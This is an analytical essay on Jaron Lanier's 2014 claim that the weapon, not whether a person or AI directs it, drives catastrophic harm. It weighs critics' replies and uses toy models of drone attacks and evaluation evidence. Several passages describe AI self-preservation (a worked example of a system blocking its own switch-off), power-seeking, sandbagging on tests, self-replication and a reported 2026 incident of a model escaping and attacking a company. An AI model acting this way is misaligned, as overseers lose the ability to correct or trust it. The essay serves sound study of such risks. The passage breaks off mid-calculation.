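# Is the debate over AI catastrophe a distraction from controlling who can cause physical harm?

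## Lanier's argument and the five claims inside it

Artificial intelligence might contribute to a catastrophe because people use it to do harm, or because AI systems act against the will of the people meant to control them. Scientists and technology executives have warned of the second possibility for years, and critics have replied for about as long that these warnings distract from more immediate dangers. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made an unusually concrete version of this objection in *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He argued that the danger comes from cheap devices that can kill, and that it hardly matters whether a person or a program directs them.

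Lanier is best known for virtual reality, for which he developed the first headsets and gloves in the 1980s. He has worked at Microsoft since 2006, on terms that let him speak for himself and not for the company. In the autumn of 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, a book about what happens once machines surpass people in general intelligence, and the press was reporting warnings about AI from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Lanier had these reports in mind when he visited John Brockman, the editor of Edge, a website where scientists publish essays and answer one another. He talked for an hour without interruption. As he was leaving, the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff arrived, with a front-page article due that week on autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without a further human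 decision. Brockman published the talk on 14 November 2014 and invited comments. Edge lists eighteen respondents, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who disagreed with Lanier. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also disagreed. Utopia or Dystopia's *is ai a myth* (2014), a blog post from the end of that month, grouped Lanier with several other sceptics at the time, including the philosopher John Searle.

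Lanier spends most of the talk not on weapons but on what he calls the mythology of AI, the belief that engineers are creating a new kind of being that will exceed people and then rule or destroy them. He likes the techniques, and had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on recognising faces, but he thinks the mythology does damage. It leads to promises that engineers cannot keep, and then to the collapses in funding known as AI winters. It makes people trust recommendation software whose quality nobody can check, because the software has already shaped the choices it measures. It also hides the human translators whose work machine translation copies every day without payment. He compares all this to a religion in which people labour for a god and a priesthood collects the proceeds. He turns to whether AI will "destroy civilization" only after making these criticisms.

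### The thought experiment

Lanier imagines that somebody finds a way to 3D-print a small flying drone that can kill a person and is cheap to make. He describes two cases. In the first, disaffected teenagers, terrorists or others start killing people at random with so many drones that it is hard to find them all and shut them down, and more keep coming. In the second, "so-called artificial intelligence, some kind of big data scheme", does exactly the same thing, directing itself, taking over 3D printers and sending the drones out to kill. He asks whether it makes any difference which of the two it is.

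Lanier answers that "the part that causes the problem is the actuator". In engineering, an actuator is the component that turns a signal into movement, but Lanier uses the word more widely, for the device that turns a decision into a physical effect. His actuator is a drone, but a printer or a valve in a chemical plant would also count. In this report, the controller is the person, group or AI system that decides what the actuator does. Lanier even suggests that, with enough drones about, no controller is needed, since "an utterly random process" would do.

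The controller in the second case is what engineers now call an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or machines. Lanier's example is narrower than the fear he meant it to answer, that machines will "take over the planet". In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power against the will of the people meant to control them. Lanier's AI gains no power by using the swarm to kill pedestrians at random, and it does nothing to keep control of what it has seized. He also stipulates that the AI does exactly what the teenagers do, which partly decides the question in advance by excluding any advantage an AI might have over them.

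Lanier says at one point that the drones may never spread, but a little later he expects "a whole bunch" of harmful actuators to arrive soon. He is firm that preventing AI from ever existing would do nothing about what people are actually afraid of.

### Five claims

The passage runs to a few paragraphs, and in it Lanier makes at least five separate claims.

1. The controller makes no difference. If the same drones do the same killing, the harm is the same whoever sent them, and the AI component is "of little importance".
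2. No algorithm is good enough to run such an attack "for the time being". This is a claim about the technology of 2014, and by its own wording it can expire.
3. Policy should aim at the actuator. Actuator-level control means rules and defences aimed at the dangerous device or material, whoever directs it. The alternative is AI-level control: rules and safeguards aimed at the AI system that might direct or assist an attack. Lanier calls it "totally misdirected" to attack the problem there instead.
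4. Talk of AI takeover diverts attention from that work. It is "a massive misdirection". The general name for such an effect is crowding out, in which one concern reduces the attention, money or law-making that another receives. Many critics of AI companies made a similar charge in 2023, usually on behalf of other neglected harms.
5. People prefer the talk because it spares them an uncomfortable political problem. If dangerous devices are about to become common, someone has to decide how to stop people doing harm with them, and that will take "some kind of new societal structure that isn't perfect anarchy". Nobody in the technology world, Lanier says, wants to face this.

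These claims need to be judged separately, because one can be true when another is false. If claim 2 is false, and some AI agent can already commandeer printers and send out drones, claim 3 may still be true. A rule that keeps the drones out of circulation, or a defence that brings them down, works against the agent as well as against the teenagers. One could even argue that the case for claim 3 is then stronger, since the same measure would stop two kinds of attacker. Claim 2 could also be true and claim 3 false, if no AI can do the job but the drone's parts are so common in harmless products that no government could police them. Policy would then have to aim at the people who want to kill.

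Claim 3 does not follow from claim 1, though Lanier moves from one to the other within a few sentences as if it did. In a road accident the car does the damage whoever is driving, yet governments license drivers as well as inspecting cars. What causes an injury is a separate question from where a rule can most easily prevent it. Claim 3 also doesn't depend on claim 1. Someone who thought an AI a much worse controller than a human, because no court can imprison it, might want access to the drones restricted for that reason.

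Claims 1 and 2 are each a reason to leave AI out of account, and Lanier needs only one of them. If the controller makes no difference, it doesn't matter whether an algorithm could be the controller. Otherwise, the case for ignoring AI depends on claim 2, the only one of the five with a time limit. In 2014 a reader could be careless about which of the two claims supported the argument. That is harder now that companies sell AI agents that work for hours without supervision.

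The last two claims are about people, not drones. Claim 4 is a factual claim about attention. It could be false even if Lanier is right about actuators, for instance if the people who worry about takeover are also the ones pressing for controls on weapons. It matters only if claim 3 is true, since a diversion from useless work would be no loss. Claim 5 is about motive, and it could be false even if claim 4 is true, because one subject can crowd out another simply by being more exciting. Claim 5 also has no bearing on whether the fear is justified, since people can believe something true for a discreditable reason. Lanier cites no evidence for either claim, such as a survey, a budget or an abandoned bill. His account of what the technology world does not want to face is the impression of someone who has spent his life in it, which gives it some weight but not much.

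### What Lanier has said since

In May 2023 Lanier told the magazine UnHerd that people could use the new technologies, along with others, to destroy themselves, and added: "I'm not anti-doomist." Stover (2023), in *Will AI make us crazy?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes his particular fear that people will "use our technology to become mutually unintelligible" and so lose the understanding they need to survive. Semafor's *Bottom Line* (2023), a notice for a television interview that September, too strongly summed up his position as "Humanity has nothing to fear". He fears what people will do to themselves with software, and thinks outcomes like those in the *Terminator* films are "vanishingly unlikely" provided that people treat AI as a human project and not as an alien intelligence. That condition makes safety depend on how people think about AI, and therefore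 on how they design and deploy it.

An example Lanier gave UnHerd fits poorly with claim 1. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed because of a module that corrected the aircraft's flight path, and hundreds of people died. Lanier blamed the way the company sold the module, what it withheld about it, and how it trained the pilots, rather than the module itself. He said the pilots should always have been able to control the module. But an airliner is an actuator in his sense, and in this case it mattered a good deal whether software or a person was flying it. The example fits his later theme, that the harm comes from the arrangements around a technology, better than it fits his 2014 argument.

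Lanier's explanation of why people talk about AI takeover has changed. In 2014 he argued that such talk let them escape a hard choice about who may have dangerous devices. The UnHerd interview keeps part of this argument. He suspects that many people prefer the "mystical version" of AI because it "lets them off the hook" and leaves them free to sit in awe of their inventions. For the same reason, he did not sign that spring's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He thought the letter still treated the technology as an alien entity, which nobody would know how to regulate. By January 2026, in the second part of *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a conversation on the Beauty At Work podcast, he was attributing the talk to films. He said the young engineers at AI companies grew up on *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* and have no other stories with which to describe what they are building,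 so they announce that it will kill everybody and ask for more money. This may well be right about some of them, but it is a different theory from claim 5, because people who lack other stories aren't necessarily avoiding anything.

Of Lanier's later statements, the most relevant to his old argument is about responsibility. In January 2026 he debated Ben Goertzel, the chief executive of the AI company SingularityNET. "I don't care how autonomous your AI is", Lanier said, according to IT Brief UK's *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (2026); "some human has to be responsible for what it does". He argued that law and society rest on people being real, and that handing responsibility to a machine would "undo civilisation". Goertzel answered that societies can choose to recognise an AI as an autonomous agent, and that with wisely written rules this need not undo civilisation.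 A TechRadar column, *Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI*, sided with Lanier and complained that AI companies now act first and beg forgiveness later.

This is compatible with claim 1, because who caused the physical damage and who must answer for it are separate questions. Lanier can say that the drones are equally deadly in both of his cases and still insist that a court find a human defendant in each. But it widens claim 3. A rule that makes some person liable for an AI's actions targets the people behind the AI, and he now thinks society cannot do without such a rule. The thought experiment also shows how hard the rule would be to apply. The teenagers are obvious defendants, but in the other case the AI directed itself, and the candidates include the company that trained it, whoever set it running and the owners of the printers. In May 2026 he went further. In the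 Foresight Institute podcast episode *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, he proposed an approach to AI safety modeled on multi-factor authentication, in which a computer requires several independent proofs of identity before it lets anyone in. If that means checks on what an AI system may do, it is AI-level control, the kind of measure he dismissed in 2014.

Nothing in these interviews, lectures and news reports shows Lanier revising claim 2. He has not returned to the printed drones or said whether an algorithm could now run them. He has continued to oppose the much larger idea of super-intelligent AI. Jaron Lanier's website lists an article he wrote for *Nature* in April 2025 on the "dangerous fantasies" behind the quest for it. In the first part of Beauty At Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, he called it a "great fallacy" to believe that computers can become arbitrarily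 smart, because the belief assumes that people will stop being creative. At an April 2026 lecture described in Brown University's *Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026), he said that AI is a collaboration among the people whose writing went into it, and mocked the picture of an "alien angel" come to save or kill everyone. In November 2026, a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026), said that he questioned the treatment of chatbots as a new species and warned that their makers may be building another addictive product, as the social media companies did.

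None of this settles whether an AI could run the attack he described. To send out drones, a program would have to be competent at a limited number of practical tasks, but it would not have to be alive, a new species, or arbitrarily smart. An AI that is a collaboration among millions of human writers might be competent at those tasks as easily as an alien intelligence.

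## Whether it matters if a person or an AI directs the weapons

The argument for claim 1, that the controller makes no difference, runs in four steps:

1. The harm in an attack depends on what the drones do: how many fly, where they go and whom they hit.
2. In both of Lanier's cases the drones do the same things.
3. So the harm is the same in both cases.
4. So it is of little importance, in general, whether a person or an AI directs such weapons.

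The first three steps are sound, since the victim of a drone is dead whether a teenager or an AI sent it. The fourth doesn't follow from them. Step 2 is true only because Lanier stipulated it, while step 4 is a claim about the real world. To get from step 2 to step 4, he has to assume that if an AI took over from the teenagers, the weapon, the number of weapons and how they were used would all stay the same. He never states this assumption, and his critics have good reason to reject it.

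Stuart Russell challenged the same premise in a different dispute. Some roboticists, including Ron Arkin, think autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths in war. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) objected that this assumes the robots will have the same opportunities to kill, in the same numbers and places, as soldiers would have had. He compared it to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they had once thrown spears. Arkin hopes the new weapons will be safer and Lanier thinks the AI in them hardly matters, but both assume that replacing a person with an AI won't change how often or where weapons are used.

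Even if the teenagers and the AI do equal harm on the first day of an attack, the harm may not be equal by the tenth, because police would try to stop them differently. To stop the AI, police would look for computers rather than people.

### The replies of Muehlhauser and Russell

In a footnote to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on “The Myth of AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser responded to the drone example by comparing Lanier's view to the idea that humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their "superior intelligence". Chimpanzees also have hands, but hands alone have not given them much power. People also had to invent most of the actuators they now command, from ploughs to missiles, so having those actuators depends partly on intelligence. But the analogy is loose, because it compares whole species over many thousands of years, while a drone attack might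 last a week. It is a good reply to the claim that intelligence has nothing to do with power, but a weaker reply to the claim that intelligence adds little to a given attack with a given weapon.

Russell's reply on Edge, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who demonstrated the fission of uranium in March 1939 and went home believing that the world was headed for grief. Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, while crossing a road in London. The day before, Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, had dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". Russell uses the story to answer people who are sure that a technology is centuries away, so it bears mainly on claim 2. It also bears on claim 1, though Russell does not use it that way. Uranium was the same metal after Szilard crossed the road,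 but somebody now had an idea of what to do with it. However, turning the idea into a bomb took an enormous industrial effort, which is a point in Lanier's favour. Russell did not offer the story as proof that AI will end in disaster. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a summary by a Cambridge research centre, he thought a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance of disaster was enough to justify concern.

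In the argument's central passage, Russell writes that he is worried about a machine's skill at making high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". FHI, the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded, reprinted the passage. A decision has high quality, in this sense, if its expected result scores well on the utility function, the measure of success that the designer supplies. A system can therefore make excellent decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Suppose an outcome has *n* variables and the designer's measure includes only *k* of them. A system that maximises the measure will often push the remaining variables to extremes, because it loses nothing by doing so and may gain a little. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible.

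*Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, mocks a standard example in which an AI given the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam floods a town. Two variables might matter here, the level of the reservoir and the flow into the valley, and the AI's goal covers only the first. An engineer operating the same valve would consider the town without being told to. Pinker doubts that anyone would install such a system untested. He may be right, but that concerns only how likely the accident is. If it happened, the difference in outcome would come from the controller, because the AI and the engineer would have had the same valve.

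### Why many goals make resources useful

Russell also argued that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. Philosophers call goals that serve another goal in this way instrumental goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro calls them "rational drives". His list, in an essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), includes avoiding being turned off, gaining computing power and money, and making copies of oneself. Muehlhauser's example in MIRI's reply to Lanier is an AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It has nothing against people, but it can calculate more digits if it turns everything available into computers, and people might try to stop it.

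As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI system has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at a task if nobody switches it off first, and a 0.2 chance of being switched off. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Now suppose it can prevent the switch-off, but the effort lowers its chance of success to 0.85. If completing the task is its only goal, it will prevent the switch-off, since 0.85 is more than 0.72. The calculation doesn't depend on what the task is, which is why the conclusion is supposed to hold for so many goals. If the system also placed enough value on obeying the person at the switch, it would not prevent the switch-off.

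The supply of actuators may depend on who or what controls them, which affects claim 1. The teenagers might stop when they get bored or run out of drones, but an AI with an open-ended goal would have a reason to get more drones and to keep anyone from interfering.

Pinker has objected to this line of thought since the original Edge discussion. He says intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that people want to dominate because they evolved by competing for mates and resources, and that engineers have no reason to build such desires into a machine. Muehlhauser agrees that intelligence and final goals are independent, and he considers it anthropomorphic to picture AI systems as megalomaniacs. They disagree about whether a system with harmless final goals would still seek power as a means to achieve them.

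In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), Pinker debated Russell and disputed the idea that every complex system tries to preserve itself. He said that his iPhone takes no steps to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to protect the colony and not itself. These examples refute that idea, but they don't address the argument about instrumental goals, which concerns systems that plan. The phone does not choose among actions by predicting their results. The bee gives up its life where that serves the colony, and a planning system would likewise accept its own destruction if that were the best way to finish its job, but for most jobs it isn't.

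Pinker's better objection is that engineers never build anything with a single goal. A car has brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler as well as an engine, and he argued that a machine that pursued one aim regardless of everything else would be stupid, not superintelligent. Russell answered that the number of goals doesn't matter, because any set of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and no designer can be sure of having included everything people care about. Nobody would list the colour of the sky, he said, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it. His answer shows that adding goals doesn't guarantee safety, but not how often the omissions would be dangerous. Russell also said in the debate that he did not find human extinction by superintelligent AI particularly plausible, partly because there would probably be early warnings. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich,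 another essayist excerpted by MIRI, thinks that engineers can easily limit the resources available to a new system, as they do whenever they test one.

The argument from instrumental goals gives a reason to expect trouble from a capable planner with an incomplete goal and loose limits on its resources. That is a serious concern about AI takeover, but a simpler objection to claim 1 applies even if AI systems never seek anything for themselves.

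### A small model of an attack

Someone has to fly the drones. Suppose that each drone can make one flight a day and that every flight needs an operator's attention. The number of flights per day is then the smaller of two quantities:

flights per day = min(devices available, operators × flights per operator)

Suppose a hypothetical attacker has 20 operators who can each manage 5 flights a day. Together they can make 100 flights a day, however many drones the attacker has. Software that needs no operators could at best use every drone.

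| Devices available | Flights per day, 20 human operators | Flights per day, software |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

Whether a person or an AI directs the weapons makes no difference with 50 devices, as Lanier says, but it makes a tenfold difference with 1,000. It starts to matter above 100 devices, when there are more drones than operators. Lanier's thought experiment is well beyond that point, because his drones are cheap, there are too many to find, and more keep coming, so the conditions he chose are those under which the controller is likely to matter most.

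The table also shows that a measure can work against one controller and not the other. If the police seize 600 of 1,000 drones, the software loses 600 flights a day and the human team loses none. Arresting half of the operators halves the human team's flights but doesn't affect the software's.

Russell made the same point by comparing autonomous weapons with rifles. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, supported by something close to a whole country. A few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons. He told a House of Lords committee, in UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), that one person or a small group could launch as many as they could afford. But he also said that autonomy gives no particular advantage at small scale, where human pilots will be more effective for the foreseeable future.

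The model can also account for the quality of each flight. If a flight under software is only half as effective as one under a human pilot, the software's flights with 1,000 devices are worth 500 human ones. The team can make only 100, so the software is more dangerous. With 50 devices, the software's flights are worth 25 human ones, and the team is more dangerous. Claim 1 is then false in both rows.

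The teenagers could use the software too, which complicates the model in Lanier's favor. If the drones fly themselves, a few teenagers with 1,000 of them belong in the right-hand column, and it no longer matters much whether a person or another program gave the order to start. The table depends on how many drones one decision-maker can use at once. Lanier leaves that number open because he never says who is flying the drones in his first case. The number of operators also stops being a constraint if, as he suggests, "an utterly random process" would do given enough drones, because then aim doesn't matter and nobody needs to steer. But in that case, either the drones steer themselves or most of them miss their targets.

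### Other differences between controllers

The model covers only labour. Controllers also differ in skill, and a lack of it can hold back even a group that has almost everything else, as it did the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Aum came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have had. As far as anyone can tell, the programme harmed no one. Its head had trained in a related field and lacked what Bleek calls tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't easily get from a book. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a team that interviewed former members, also stressed the need for a "hands-on feel", according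 to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult's chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995, however, killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

With the same money and members, a more skilled controller might have done far more harm, which is evidence against claim 1. It is less clear that an AI could have been that controller. Some of the skills the cult lacked were manual, and advice is a poor substitute for practice. Bleek also thinks the programme had several other weaknesses, any of which might have made it fail, and he warns against generalising from so strange a group.

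An AI without a body would need people to carry out physical tasks for it. Pinker writes that without human cooperation, an AI bent on power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". But people can cooperate without knowing what they are part of. About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out its crimes in person, while ordinary members staffed its production facilities, and Bleek thinks that many of them did so unknowingly. An AI that could pay people, or tell them a plausible story, might get help in the same way. Its helpers would be actuators in Lanier's broad sense, but no government could restrict the supply of people as it might restrict the supply of drones.

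People can also back out. A pilot may refuse to attack the target, and a conspirator may confess. Russell describes autonomous weapons as immune to bribery and to pleas for mercy. That is true of a weapon that follows its program, but an AI trained to refuse violent requests would be less willing to direct weapons than Lanier's teenagers. Terrorists often have demands, and the police can negotiate with them. An AI with demands might bargain too, but a program carrying out a mistaken instruction would have nothing to bargain about.

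Fear of punishment had a large effect on Aum. In 1990 the police, who did not know about the weapons, arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its facilities. According to CNAS, Danzig's team thought the police had been "remarkably lax", but their occasional actions still led the cult to shelve its programmes several times. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in another of the essays excerpted by MIRI, doubts that fear of punishment would work on machines. He asks what it would mean to fine or imprison a machine, and says that the threat of execution would have no effect unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself.

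Schneier's argument doesn't fit easily with Omohundro's. If capable systems tend to resist being turned off, they have something to lose, so a threat to turn them off might deter them, though it might equally lead them to hide. If they don't care about being turned off, nobody can deter them, but they should also be easier to shut down because they won't resist.

Aum also returned to its weapons programmes after repeated failures and tried other means when one did not work, although its leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, which probably made it harder for them to learn. A controller that can tell when a method has failed and switch to another is harder to stop by taking away any one device than Lanier's random process, which could do neither.

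The clearest case of a difference in speed comes from finance. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital made a mistake while installing new code in the system that sent its orders to the market. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered an old, defective function. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, the system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Muehlhauser cited the case in 2014 against the claim that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted.

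A room full of confused human traders with the same market connection could not have lost the money that way. But Knight's software was not intelligent, and nobody died. Trading orders also travel faster than drones, which fly across a city at the same speed whether a person or an AI directs them. Decision speed can still matter with physical weapons. In the Future of Life Institute debate, Russell said Iraqi forces in the first Gulf War were paralysed because they could not respond as fast as the allies decided. The commanders on both sides were human, so the example does not show how much speed AI would add.

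Software also repeats its mistakes. A thousand drones running one program may all make the same error, whereas twenty pilots will misidentify different people for different reasons. Common Dreams (2021) likens the difference between human and algorithmic error to the difference between mailing a letter and tweeting. The uniformity can also help defenders, because a weakness they find in one drone is likely to exist in all of them.

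The SEC's complaint about Knight also supports Lanier's argument in another way. One of the missing safeguards was a check immediately before orders reached the market, which could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. This check would have worked whether a program or a person had sent the orders. The case counts against claim 1 and, if anything, supports claim 3.

### When the controller makes no difference

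Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, gives the best reason to think Lanier's critics expect too much of intelligence. In the essay that MIRI excerpts, he complains that talk of an intelligence explosion "fetishizes" intelligence as "a monolithic superpower". He spent an hour reading the news about the Middle East and thinking, but didn't find a solution. He was fairly sure that a mind as good as a person's but a thousand times faster wouldn't have found one either. Computer scientists also know of large classes of problems for which no amount of cleverness can replace the required computing power. Pinker adds that an intelligent system has to learn about the world by interacting with it, at the pace of events.

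Norvig's doubt clearly applies to the bottleneck model, because a controller with 50 drones can't fly a fifty-first, however intelligent it is. The doubt applies less well to the attack itself. Norvig's example is peace in the Middle East, which requires millions of people to agree, but an attack doesn't need its victims' agreement. He also says that intelligence helps with many problems, such as predicting the motions of a billion stars, and steering a large number of machines at once looks more like that than like making peace.

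Claim 1 therefore holds when there are fewer devices than people able to use them, and the controller cannot get more devices, recruit helpers or switch to other means. The task must also be simple enough that people and software do it about equally well, and the attack must end before anyone could deter, bargain with or shut down the attacker. An attack with a few drones that are hard to replace might meet all these conditions.

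Lanier's swarm fails the first test if people have to fly the drones. If the drones fly themselves, he is closer to being right that it makes no difference whether teenagers or an AI sent them, but only because software is doing work that would otherwise require hundreds of pilots.

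## What would show that an AI able to run such attacks exists

Claim 2 is about whether software could do that work. Lanier wrote that no algorithm was "good enough to do that", but he didn't say how good one would have to be. Without a standard, the argument can't be settled, because a believer can point to any impressive demonstration and a sceptic can reply that it wasn't the real thing.

It isn't clear what "that" refers to. Lanier had just mentioned an algorithm "running" the drones, which may mean only that software flies them to their targets. A broader reading, which includes taking over the printers, fits his thought experiment better. It is also more charitable to Lanier, since an AI could fly drones well and still be unable to do the rest.

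### What the AI would have to do

On the wider reading, an AI is good enough if it can do seven things:

1. form a plan and keep to it, changing it when something goes wrong;
2. obtain money and accounts;
3. get devices made;
4. direct them in the physical world;
5. coordinate many of them at once;
6. replace the ones it loses;
7. continue when people try to stop it.

Lanier's swarm is meant to last, so it needs replacements and a way to resist the police. An attack that ended within an hour might need no replacements and little such resistance. The work could also be split between programs, with one planning the attack and a separate autopilot doing the flying.

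The list doesn't specify how much help the AI may have from people. An AI that orders parts from an unsuspecting workshop has still had its devices made, as a human attacker would have. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs special safeguards, likewise counts a model as acting without human direction even if it has to trick people into helping. But if a willing person supplies the plan and the money and the AI only steers, the AI is a tool, and this is Lanier's first case with better equipment. It is reasonable to require that the AI form the plan and keep it going, even if people carry out some of the steps. Claim 2 then has a strict version, that no AI could do all seven things alone, and a stronger one, that no AI could do them even with a few paid or deceived helpers. The stronger version is easier to refute and may be refuted years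 before the strict one.

### Capability, propensity and access

Asking whether such an AI exists can mean asking about its capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do), or its access (what it has the means to do). Claim 2 is only about capability, since that is what "good enough" means. People often defend it by saying that no AI has ever carried out such an attack, but that would also be true if AI systems were capable of one and lacked only the propensity or the access.

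Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists capabilities, propensities and affordances (what a system's surroundings allow it to do) separately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra states that the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". The distinction also matters for safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows three arguments that a model won't cause severe harm by itself, each of which can fail while the others hold: the model can't do the task alone, its values or instructions rule the task out, or the system around it withholds the necessary permissions.

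Capability, access and propensity are not fully independent. A capable system can sometimes get access that nobody gave it, as Lanier's AI does when it takes over the printers. People can also supply the propensity by telling an obedient system to attack. To learn about a system's own propensity, testers have to watch what it does when nobody has asked for harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a test in September 2026. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its suppliers, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. This is evidence about propensity, and it would be worrying even if the system were not capable enough to succeed.

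### Ranking the evidence

A real incident is the strongest evidence, because it shows that the AI was capable of the attack, had the access it needed and, unless somebody ordered the attack, was inclined to carry it out. But one incident doesn't show how often the AI would succeed, and investigators may never find out how much people helped. It may not even settle whether the AI has crossed a capability threshold set in advance. After an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company in 2026, experts disagreed about whether it had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). One thought the level might require a more severe kind of security flaw. Another, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, said that if this incident did not count, OpenAI needed to explain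 how its threshold worked.

The next test is an end-to-end exercise, in which organisers would give the AI the whole task, with harmless devices in place of weapons, while a team of people tried to stop it. Repeating the exercise would give a success rate, which they could compare with that of a human team given the same task. They would learn little about the AI's propensity to attack, because they would have told it to try, or about its access, because they would have provided it. They would also have to prevent their staff from quietly helping the AI with the hard steps.

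A simulated exercise is weaker evidence, because its designers decide what can go wrong and can't think of everything. They might leave out suppliers who ask awkward questions, radios that fail, or police who change their methods after the first day. A simulation can also make an attack look harder than it would be, since defenders who know that one is coming may be harder to beat than real ones who don't.

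Most published tests cover single functions, which is cheaper and safer. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups its autonomy tests into basic precursor skills, simplified AI research and simplified self-replication, in which a model has to copy itself onto other computers. AISI tests self-replication with RepliBench, which covers stages such as obtaining money and computing power, copying the model, and keeping access to the new machine. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

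One reason for caution is that an attack succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose an attack has six stages, one for each function on the list except continuing under opposition, which the AI would need to do throughout. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances of completing each stage.

| Chance of success at each stage | Chance of completing all six |
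|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9⁶ = 53% |
| 50% | 0.5⁶ = 1.6% |
| 50%, with a second try at every stage | 0.75⁶ = 18% |
| 99% at five stages, 10% at the other | 0.99⁵ × 0.1 = 9.5% |

A system that passes every single-function test nine times in ten would therefore fail at the whole attack almost half the time. A second try at each stage raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 75% and the chance of completing the attack more than elevenfold, but it is available only if the first failure doesn't give the attack away. The last row shows that five excellent results mean little if nobody has tested the weakest function. If people reliably take over two of the six stages from a system that manages each of them half the time, the chance of completing the attack also rises, from 1.6% to about 6%.

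Assuming independence can make the estimate too low or too high. Stages that depend on the same skill tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, if a system manages either all six stages or none, a 50% chance at each stage means a 50% chance of completing the attack. Software can also make many attempts. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1.6% chance of success, would produce at least one success 79% of the time. However, copies of one program are likely to fail for the same reason, and the early failures would warn the police.

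Benchmark scores, the results of standard sets of tasks that a computer usually marks, are less direct evidence that an AI could run a real attack. They are useful for comparing models and tracking progress, but the tasks are tidy and chosen partly because they are easy to mark. OpenAI uses automated tests to flag models that may have reached a dangerous level, then checks the results with slower "deep dives", which include laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, lists the relation between benchmark scores and real-world capability in its *Progress Report* (2025) as one of the things it still wants to understand better.

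Expert judgement is the weakest evidence on its own, and Lanier's claim 2 is an example of it. But every threshold depends on it, because somebody has to decide what a mixture of results adds up to. Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also matters who the experts work for. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum essay, criticises OpenAI for certifying its own models on self-improvement with no outside evaluator, although outsiders help test them for biological and cyber dangers. The essay proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That would remove a conflict of interest, but those bodies would still rely on judgement.

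### What a failed test shows

A system may do worse in a test than in use because the testers gave it poor tools or badly written instructions. Criminals or hobbyists may later find better ones. For this reason, OpenAI treats any one test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, because a refusal is evidence of what a model tends to do and would otherwise look like inability. Google accepts that other people may work harder to draw out a model's abilities than it does in its own assessments.

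A model may also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a January summary by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI found models could sometimes do this when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did it spontaneously. OpenAI's approach is to find a test that overcomes sandbagging or else cautiously assume a high level of ability.

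A second invented example shows how much these possibilities matter. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that a system is capable of the attack, and that a capable system fails the test 30% of the time, while an incapable one fails 95% of the time. Out of 200 such systems, 100 would be capable, and 30 of those would fail. Of the 100 incapable ones, 95 would fail. So 125 systems fail, and 30 of them are capable:

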